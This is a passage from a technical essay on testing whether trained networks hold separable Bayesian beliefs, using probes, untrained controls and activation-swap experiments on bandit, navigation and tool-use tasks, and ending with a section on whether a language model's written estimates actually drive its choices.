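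Two further comparisons looked for the cause. In the first, training also rewarded the modified network for making its vector predict the true hidden quantity. This made almost no difference, apart from a small improvement on Raven's matrices. A linear readout could already recover the hidden quantity from the vector on most tasks, without this extra training. (Altering the vector also changed the predictions in the right way, at least in Alchemy.)

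The second comparison replaced the second network with the true formula, which for linear regression multiplies the inferred slope by the new x. Accuracy outside the training range improved greatly on most tasks where the formula was available, so the modified networks had usually inferred the right quantity but hadn't learned to use it properly. The exception was regression on functions generated by small random neural networks, where the true formula did poorly. Mittal and colleagues suspect that the hidden quantity, all the weights of the random network, was too hard to infer.

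Suppose a modified network has correctly inferred a slope of 1.5, but its second stage has learned to multiply the slope by x only for x between −2 and 2, and treats any larger x as 2. At x = 5 it predicts 3 instead of 7.5, even though the inferred slope is correct.

The same can happen with rewards. Suppose an agent can track a lead of any size, receives the penalty as an input, and is trained on penalties between 50 and 120. Waiting for a lead of two is right for all of them, so its action rule doesn't need to use the penalty. With a penalty of 20, the agent will probably still wait for a lead of two and earn 31.8, the same as the five-state counter. Fitting a new action rule for this penalty raises the agent's return to 43.3 but leaves the counter's unchanged.

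These experiments involve predictions rather than rewards. They also don't establish that the networks carry a full posterior, because the readout recovers only one value of the hidden quantity. The basic linear task has one slope and at least 16 examples, so very little uncertainty is left for the vector to represent. However, the experiments show that a network can identify the task correctly and still fail when the question changes. In linear regression, this pattern persisted when Mittal and colleagues varied the number of inputs, the number of examples and the size of the network.

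### How an agent can pass without stored beliefs

Some changes are easy to handle because of how a task presents its evidence. Orhan and Ma trained a network on just 50 examples in which two cues were always equally reliable, then tested it with one cue up to five times as strong as the other. The network correctly gave more weight to the stronger cue, and its error was about 11% above the optimum. They attribute this partly to the task, in which the right answer doesn't change when both cues become stronger by the same factor, and partly to how such networks tend to behave outside their training range.

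In this experiment, a more reliable cue produces more activity in the network's input units. A network that added up the activity from both cues and found its center would therefore give more weight to the more reliable cue, even though no part of the network estimated reliability. With strengths of 5 and 25, the second cue would count five times as much as the first.

Training with many rewards is another explanation. Suppose a network trains on penalties of 20, 100 and 300, and learns at the start of each game which one applies. It could run a different counter for each penalty and open a door at a lead of one, two or three, respectively. Its choices would be optimal for all three, and if it learned a smooth relationship between penalty and lead, it might also do well with penalties not used in training. But its memory would depend on the penalty. With a penalty of 20, its counter would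 never go above one, so the network would fail the third condition.

Changing the reward late can reveal such an agent. Suppose the penalty rises from 100 to 300 just after the lead reaches two, before the agent opens a door. An agent that has kept the lead needs only one more report for the same side, while an agent that switches to a separate counter starts again from 0 and needs three.

A transformer that recounts the reports in its context after receiving the new penalty would choose correctly however late the reward changed, without having stored either the lead or the posterior beforehand.

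## Reading and altering the network's internal state

An agent that keeps the lead and a transformer that recounts the reports differ internally, and experimenters can look for the difference in two ways. They can train a probe, a small model that estimates a quantity such as the posterior from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). They can also intervene by changing some of those activations and observing the effect on the action. A probe can show that the posterior is available inside the network, but only an intervention can show that the agent's choice depends on it.

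### Probes and the reservoir effect

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared the memories of trained LSTMs with those of Bayes-optimal agents. They used four two-armed bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In every task, two to four numbers are enough to summarize the history. The LSTMs' memories held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks.

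Mikulik and colleagues gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small network to translate the state of one into the state of the other. They then measured the state error, which is the distance between the translated state and the other agent's actual state. To measure the output error, they put the translated state into the other agent and compared its output with the original agent's. If both errors are low in both directions, each agent can simulate the other.

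When Mikulik and colleagues translated from the trained LSTM to the Bayesian agent, both errors were almost negligible. But in the bandit tasks, untrained LSTMs with random weights often had state errors as low as those of the trained ones. The team suspects a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network retains a record of what has happened because nearly every history gets its own memory state.

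Even a single number can have this property. For example, a device could start at 0 and, after each toss, halve its stored number, then add 1 if the toss was heads. Heads-heads-tails-heads gives 1.375, and tails-heads-heads-heads gives 1.75. Each of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses gives a different number, so a sufficiently flexible probe can recover the count of heads by learning which numbers go with which count, even though the device is untrained and nothing in it counts heads.

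Limiting the probe to a linear formula helps but doesn't solve the problem. For four tosses of a fair coin, the best linear formula explains 66% of the variation in the number of heads. For 20 tosses it explains only 15%, because the device gives early tosses almost no weight. In a random memory of 512 numbers, the influence of old tosses can fade at many different rates, and a linear probe can combine them.

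As in the transfer tests, the main control is therefore an untrained network with the same architecture. The experimenter applies the same probe to both networks, and the evidence is how much better it does on the trained one. The experimenter should also keep the probe simple and test it on tasks not used to fit it. Finding that the memory varies mostly along a few directions does not replace these controls, because untrained networks can show the same pattern. In Mikulik and colleagues' networks, the two to four main directions covered 88–97% of the variation after training and 93–98% before it.

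A probe can also have the wrong target. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to decide which of two distributions a new point came from, given labeled examples of both. The optimal choice depends on the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the point is under one distribution than under the other. When the distributions differed only in spread, the network ranked points almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does. Its accuracy was 83%, compared with 84% for a classifier that knew both distributions.

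Chaudhry and Gadkari then applied the network's final readout to its earlier activations. The likelihood ratio was partly visible early in the network when the distributions differed in their averages, but appeared only at the final layer when they differed in spread. But any accurate network eventually has to produce the likelihood ratio of a new point, because that ratio is the answer to the question. A belief about the task would be an estimate of the two spreads, which doesn't depend on the new point. Chaudhry and Gadkari describe their internal evidence as correlational.

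### The geometry of beliefs in small networks

Agarwal and colleagues (2025) may have made the strongest case that a network does something Bayesian internally, because they combine near-exact predictions with several kinds of internal evidence. Besides the task with hidden pairings, they used a hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence has its own transition and emission probabilities, which the network receives at the start. The exact posterior over the current state changes with every symbol.

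On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, the uncertainty in the transformer's output (its entropy) differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. On sequences of 50 symbols the error rose to 0.029 bits, with no jump at the training length. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version with no attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50, a large error given that the maximum entropy is 2.32 bits. Attention in the late layers is therefore essential for continuing the calculation on longer sequences, but matters much less at the training length.

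In the pairing task, removing any one of the six layers raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. In later layers, attention concentrated on the options that the evidence had not yet ruled out. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the first layer setting up the hypotheses, the middle layers eliminating some of them, and the last layers making the probabilities more precise.

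The removals show that these parts are necessary, but not what they compute. A network that crosses symbols off a list would also need its layers. The evidence for the hypotheses in the first layer is weaker than it looks. Attention works by matching a "query" vector against a "key" vector for each earlier token, and Agarwal and colleagues report that the keys for different inputs are unusually close to perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But for random directions in 192 dimensions, the expected value is about

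√(2 / (π · 192)) = 0.058

which is much closer to the network's. In the hidden Markov task, the network's value was 0.061, and the same formula with 256 dimensions gives 0.050. On this calculation, those keys are no closer to perpendicular than random vectors are.

The attention outputs in the pairing task also lie along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the posterior. Entropy in this task depends only on how many pairs have appeared. After five pairs, for example, 15 outputs remain possible for a new input, so the entropy is log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also ordered by position in the sequence, which the network receives as an input.

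The hidden Markov task avoids this confusion because the same position can have high or low entropy. Agarwal and colleagues used this task to examine Mamba, an architecture that carries a memory forward and uses no attention. The possible posteriors over five states form a shape with five corners, each representing certainty about one state. Mamba's final-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each most likely state. A linear probe for entropy explained 40% of its variation in Mamba but only 0.4% in an LSTM, which also predicted much less accurately.

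Entropy is a poor target for a linear probe, which may explain the low figure of 40% for a network whose entropy error was only 0.024 bits. With two states, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for the first state have the same entropy, so a linear probe could fail to recover entropy even from a network that stored the probability itself. A probe for the posterior probabilities would be more informative.

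The training target also matters, and Agarwal and colleagues describe it in one place as the next symbol and in another as the probabilities of the current hidden state. If it was the second, these are posterior networks in the sense used in the fourth section, and one would expect to find the posterior inside them. Either way, the networks predict but don't act, so the experiments can't show whether an action depends on the posterior.

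### One posterior, two decision rules

Wu and colleagues used different rewards to train agents that act. The agent must identify a hidden target from four possibilities. Before answering, it may call any of six tools. Each call returns one of three results, and the prompt gives the probability of each result for each target. Each call also uses one or two units of a limited budget, and every unit reduces the value of a correct answer by between 0.5% and 4%. The prior, the tools, the penalties for calling them and the budget change from episode to episode, so no fixed sequence of calls works well.

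The four possibilities form two groups of two. One tool helps identify the group, and each of two specialists helps tell apart the members of one group. There are also weaker shortcuts and a tool with random properties. Planning ahead is therefore valuable. If the prior is uniform and the group tool and specialists are perfectly accurate, calling the group tool raises the chance of a correct answer from 1/4 to 1/2, and calling the right specialist then raises it to 1. An agent that considers only one call would prefer a noisy shortcut that raises the chance to 0.6, but no second call could then lead to certainty.

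Wu and colleagues compare the agents with several reference policies. The optimal policy plans over all the remaining calls. A one-step policy, known as the knowledge gradient, chooses each call as if it were the last one before answering. Both use the exact posterior. On 256 sample tasks, the optimal policy scored 0.770 on average and the one-step policy scored 0.716.

They trained six-layer transformers under four conditions:

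- **Outcome reward.** The network receives only the value of its final answer.
- **One-step reward.** It receives a score for each call, based on how much more confident and certain the result makes a simple verifier.
- **Outcome-preserving reward.** It receives intermediate scores as well as the final value, but the scores leave the ranking of actions unchanged.
- **Distillation.** It imitates a softened version of the optimal policy.

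To compare the results, Wu and colleagues used 1,024 histories in which the two reference policies clearly prefer different actions.

| Training | Agrees with the optimal policy | Agrees with the one-step policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| One-step reward | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Outcome-preserving reward | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Distillation | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

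Another experiment gradually increased the credit each call received for later progress. As the training objective changed, the networks' choices shifted with it from the one-step policy to the optimal one.

Wu and colleagues then fitted linear probes for the posterior, expressed as the log odds between possibilities, to the networks trained on the outcome and one-step rewards. They fitted each probe on 20,000 histories and tested it on other tasks. The errors were 2.1% and 2.4% of the standard deviation of the log odds. They also decoded the posterior before an observation, updated it with Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the posterior decoded afterwards. The errors in this test were 2.8% and 3.1%. The probes recovered the posterior about equally well from both networks, even though the networks made opposite choices in most of the selected histories.

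The controls are better than in the 2020 study. Wu and colleagues report them for networks that had learned to imitate known algorithms, including the optimal policy for this task. With that policy, the probe's error was 1.3% for the trained network and 100% for an untrained one, no better than always guessing the average. The probe also did no better than that when its targets were shuffled. The reservoir effect probably matters less here because computing the posterior requires combining each result with the right entry in a table of probabilities, which a random network is unlikely to do in a form that a linear probe can read.

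Changing the prompt also showed that the networks used similar information differently. Raising the number of remaining calls from two to four, with the evidence and currently available actions unchanged, moved 0.19 of the action probability in the outcome-trained network but only 0.02 in the one-step network. The optimal policy moves 0.20. Reordering the evidence without changing the posterior had little effect on either network (0.014 and 0.016).

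These results support the first condition for a separable inference step about as well as a probe can, but they leave some doubt about which belief the one-step network uses. The verifier that scored its calls deliberately underweights evidence by raising each likelihood to the power 0.75, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by only 8. With a uniform prior, a network that tracked this distorted belief would have log-odds three-quarters of their correct size. A linear probe would scale them up and recover the correct posterior exactly, and the test with Bayes' rule would also come out right.

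The evidence is weaker for the second condition. The probe reads a summary token that comes just before the token that produces the action. The action token can use the summary, but it can also attend directly to the tool results. All of Wu and colleagues' interventions change the prompt, so they don't show which route the information takes.

The results give some support to the third condition, because the network trained on a one-step reward contains the posterior that the optimal policy needs. But a separate network was trained on each reward, and similar probe errors don't show that either network's internal variable would work with the other's decision rule. Both reference policies also depend on the posterior, so training on either reward would favor computing it. A more direct test would be to freeze the one-step network and fit a new action rule for the outcome reward, using the network's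 summary token as input. Wu and colleagues call the probe results "supporting diagnostics" and caution that probes don't identify a unique internal algorithm.

### Maps and tagged memories

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to navigate, using the same kind of training as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The network receives a record of exploration in a new environment and a current location, and must output the best move. Some environments are grids of 25 squares with a hidden reward. Others are mazes shaped like a branching tree, with 127 locations in the test maze.

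In the grids, the network performed almost perfectly once the record contained a single visit to the reward. It also took shortcuts through squares that the explorer had not visited. It still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan prevented the current-location token from attending to memories of the squares along the way. This suggests that it was not planning a route through those squares, even though its behavior could look that way to an observer. Its choices depended on access, in the second layer, to memories near the current location and near the goal. Probes could read the current position and the direction of the goal from the activations. Fang and Rajan suggest that the network arranges its memories into a map, calculates the direction to the goal, and moves that way.

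In the tree mazes, a left or right turn is optimal in only six locations, all on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else the best move is back toward the root, and the network tends to make it by default. Probes could read from each stored memory whether its location was on the path to the reward. The network's last layer needed to attend only to memories of the current location. Its choices became worse when the experimenters restricted it to memories from off the path. The network thus seems to tag the relevant memories in advance and look up the tag when it acts.

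Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither of two standard methods, learning the value of each location and planning step by step when it chooses. They don't test for a posterior, so this result isn't evidence against Bayesian inference. Once the record includes the reward, its location is known and little uncertainty is left to represent. A better test would use records in which the explorer hasn't found the reward. A Bayesian agent should then spread its probability over the unvisited squares, and a probe could look for that distribution.

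These results are relevant to the third condition. In the grids, the map looked much the same whether or not the record contained a reward, so the network could in principle use it for a new goal. The tags in the tree mazes mark the path to one particular reward and would be wrong if the reward moved. The same architecture, with the same kind of training, can therefore store reusable information in one task and information tied to a single goal in another.

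### Swapping the belief between histories

A direct test of separability changes only the supposed belief. For example, a bandit task might have one pull left after six. In the three histories compared here, arm B always has one win and one loss, but arm A's record differs. The table shows the choice each belief implies when both arms pay 1 and when B pays 1.5 instead.

| History | Record of A | Chance of winning, A and B | Choice if both pay 1 | Choice if B pays 1.5 |
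|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 wins, 1 loss | 0.67 and 0.50 | A | B |
| Y | 1 win, 3 losses | 0.33 and 0.50 | B | B |
| Z | 4 wins, 0 losses | 0.83 and 0.50 | A | A |

Suppose a linear probe has found a candidate for b, the variable that carries the posterior. The experimenter fixes the candidate's location and the method for changing it before running the following tests.

1. **Swap the belief.** Run the network on X, but replace b with its value from Y. The network should now pull B.
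2. **Hold the belief fixed.** Keep b at its value from X while running many other histories, with different records, orders and final pulls. The network should pull A every time.
3. **Change the reward.** Give B a payout of 1.5 and repeat the first two tests. Replacing X's belief with Z's should now change the choice from B to A, though the same swap makes no difference when both arms pay 1.

The third test detects a network that stores only a preference for one arm. X and Z both favor A under the original payouts, so such a network may not distinguish X from Z. If the network has no input for the new payout, the experimenter must fit a new action rule to b, with the controls from the previous section.

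Each test also needs a control for damage. Changing activations can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, and its choices may then be meaningless. One control replaces b with its value from a history that has the same counts in a different order, which shouldn't change the choice. Another makes a change of the same size as the swap but in a random direction, which should have much less effect than the swap.

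Mikulik and colleagues tried an early version of the swap by translating a Bayesian agent's state into a state of the LSTM. They set the network's main directions of variation to the translated values and all the others to their averages. The outputs didn't always match the Bayesian agent's. They attribute the mismatches to the LSTM using different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which share a single state in the Bayesian agent. The averaging could also have put the network into a state it doesn't normally reach, a problem the controls should detect.

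In a transformer, the experimenter also has to block the other routes by which information about the tool results could reach the action token. In Wu and colleagues' task, one could replace the summary token's activations with those from another history and stop the action token, and any other token it uses, from attending to the tool results. The action token would still have access to the costs, the budget and the tool descriptions. If, across many pairs of histories, the network then chose the action that fits the copied posterior, the second condition would have strong support.

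If the action still varies with the history while b stays fixed, and the controls rule out damage, then b isn't the only route from history to action, which refutes the claim that this b is a separable inference step. A swap of b that has no effect also refutes the claim, unless the network keeps a second copy of the posterior elsewhere. If the swap works under the old reward but b lacks the information needed for a new one, b fails the third condition.

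None of these failures rules out a different b somewhere else in the network. A recurrent network allows a more general refutation, because all its information about the past is in its memory. If two histories with different posteriors lead to exactly the same memory state, no readout, however complex, can recover the posterior. The five-state tiger counter fails in this way when an experimenter makes it keep listening at a lead of two. Real networks rarely reach exactly equal states, so in practice the refutation is to show that even a powerful probe can't distinguish the two histories. This argument doesn't work for a transformer with the whole history in its context.

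### When the translation does the work

A successful swap is good evidence only if the method for finding and changing b is simple. With a complex enough method, an experimenter can make the test succeed on a device that contains no belief.

A device could predict coin tosses by storing the whole sequence so far and looking up the answer in a table. After three tosses, the correct probability that the next is heads is 2/5 if one of them was heads and 3/5 if two were. Each sequence could have a two-part label, with the number of heads first and an arbitrary number second.

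| Second part of the label | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads-tails-tails | heads-heads-tails |
| 2 | tails-heads-tails | heads-tails-heads |
| 3 | tails-tails-heads | tails-heads-heads |

Suppose the device has stored tails-heads-tails, which has the label (1, 2). The experimenter changes the first part to 2, keeps the second, and translates the label (2, 2) back into the device's state. The device now holds heads-tails-heads and outputs 3/5, as the swap test requires. Holding the first part fixed at 1 works equally well. If a new sequence has the label (2, 3), the experimenter resets it to (1, 3), and the device outputs 2/5.

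The device passes both tests although it never counts heads. The experimenter counted them when assigning the labels, and each "change to the belief" replaced one complete history with another. An experimenter can use the same trick to attribute almost any algorithm to a network that gives the right answers and has a distinct state for every history, if the translation can be as complicated as necessary. A neural network that learns the translation from examples could do something similar without the experimenter noticing.

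The experimenter can limit this freedom by requiring a linear translation, fitting it on some histories and testing it on others with new combinations of counts. In the coin example, a linear b would be a single direction in the activations, and moving along it by the same amount should add one head whatever the sequence. The table device would probably fail this test, since nothing requires its states to be arranged that way. It also helps to try the same translation on rival algorithms. If it fits a similarity method or a fixed-length window just as well as a running count, its fit to the count isn't evidence that the network keeps one.

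However, a strict limit can also miss a real belief, because a network might store the counts, their logarithms or the estimated payout rates, and these are not linear functions of one another. It is reasonable to try a short list of such forms chosen in advance, but trying every possible form until one works would bring back the original problem. A positive result therefore always depends on an assumption about how simply networks encode what they use.

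### Beliefs that a language model writes down

Wu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and tools described in ordinary language. They fine-tuned the model with the outcome reward, the one-step reward or distillation. The outcome-trained version was again closer to the optimal policy and the one-step version closer to the knowledge gradient, even when the descriptions were worded differently from those used in training. When they shuffled the descriptions among the tools, returns fell sharply, so the model's choices depended on what the descriptions meant. These results cover only the model's behavior and don't locate a belief inside it.

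Language models can also write out an estimate before they act. An experimenter can easily read and edit this supposed belief, but the model still has the full history in its context and may choose its action from that history without using the estimate.

Suppose a model faces history X when B pays 1.5. It correctly writes that A has a 0.67 chance of winning and B a 0.50 chance, then pulls A. That action is wrong because B has the higher expected payout, 0.75. The model may have chosen A without using these estimates, for example from a habit of choosing the arm with more wins, or it may have used the estimates but ignored the payouts.

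To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter can change the written 0.67 to 0.33 without changing the history. If the model still pulls A, the written estimate probably has little influence on the choice. If it switches to B, the estimate affects the action, and the original mistake may lie in how the model combines the estimate with the payout. A second test removes the history and leaves only the written estimates. If the model's choices stay the same over many cases, the written estimates contain all the information about the past needed for those choices.

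A model could ignore its written estimate and act on an accurate posterior in its activations. It could also write a correct estimate and then make the correct choice without using it, and the text would not reveal this. Written reasoning is therefore another candidate for b and has to pass the same tests as a candidate inside the network.
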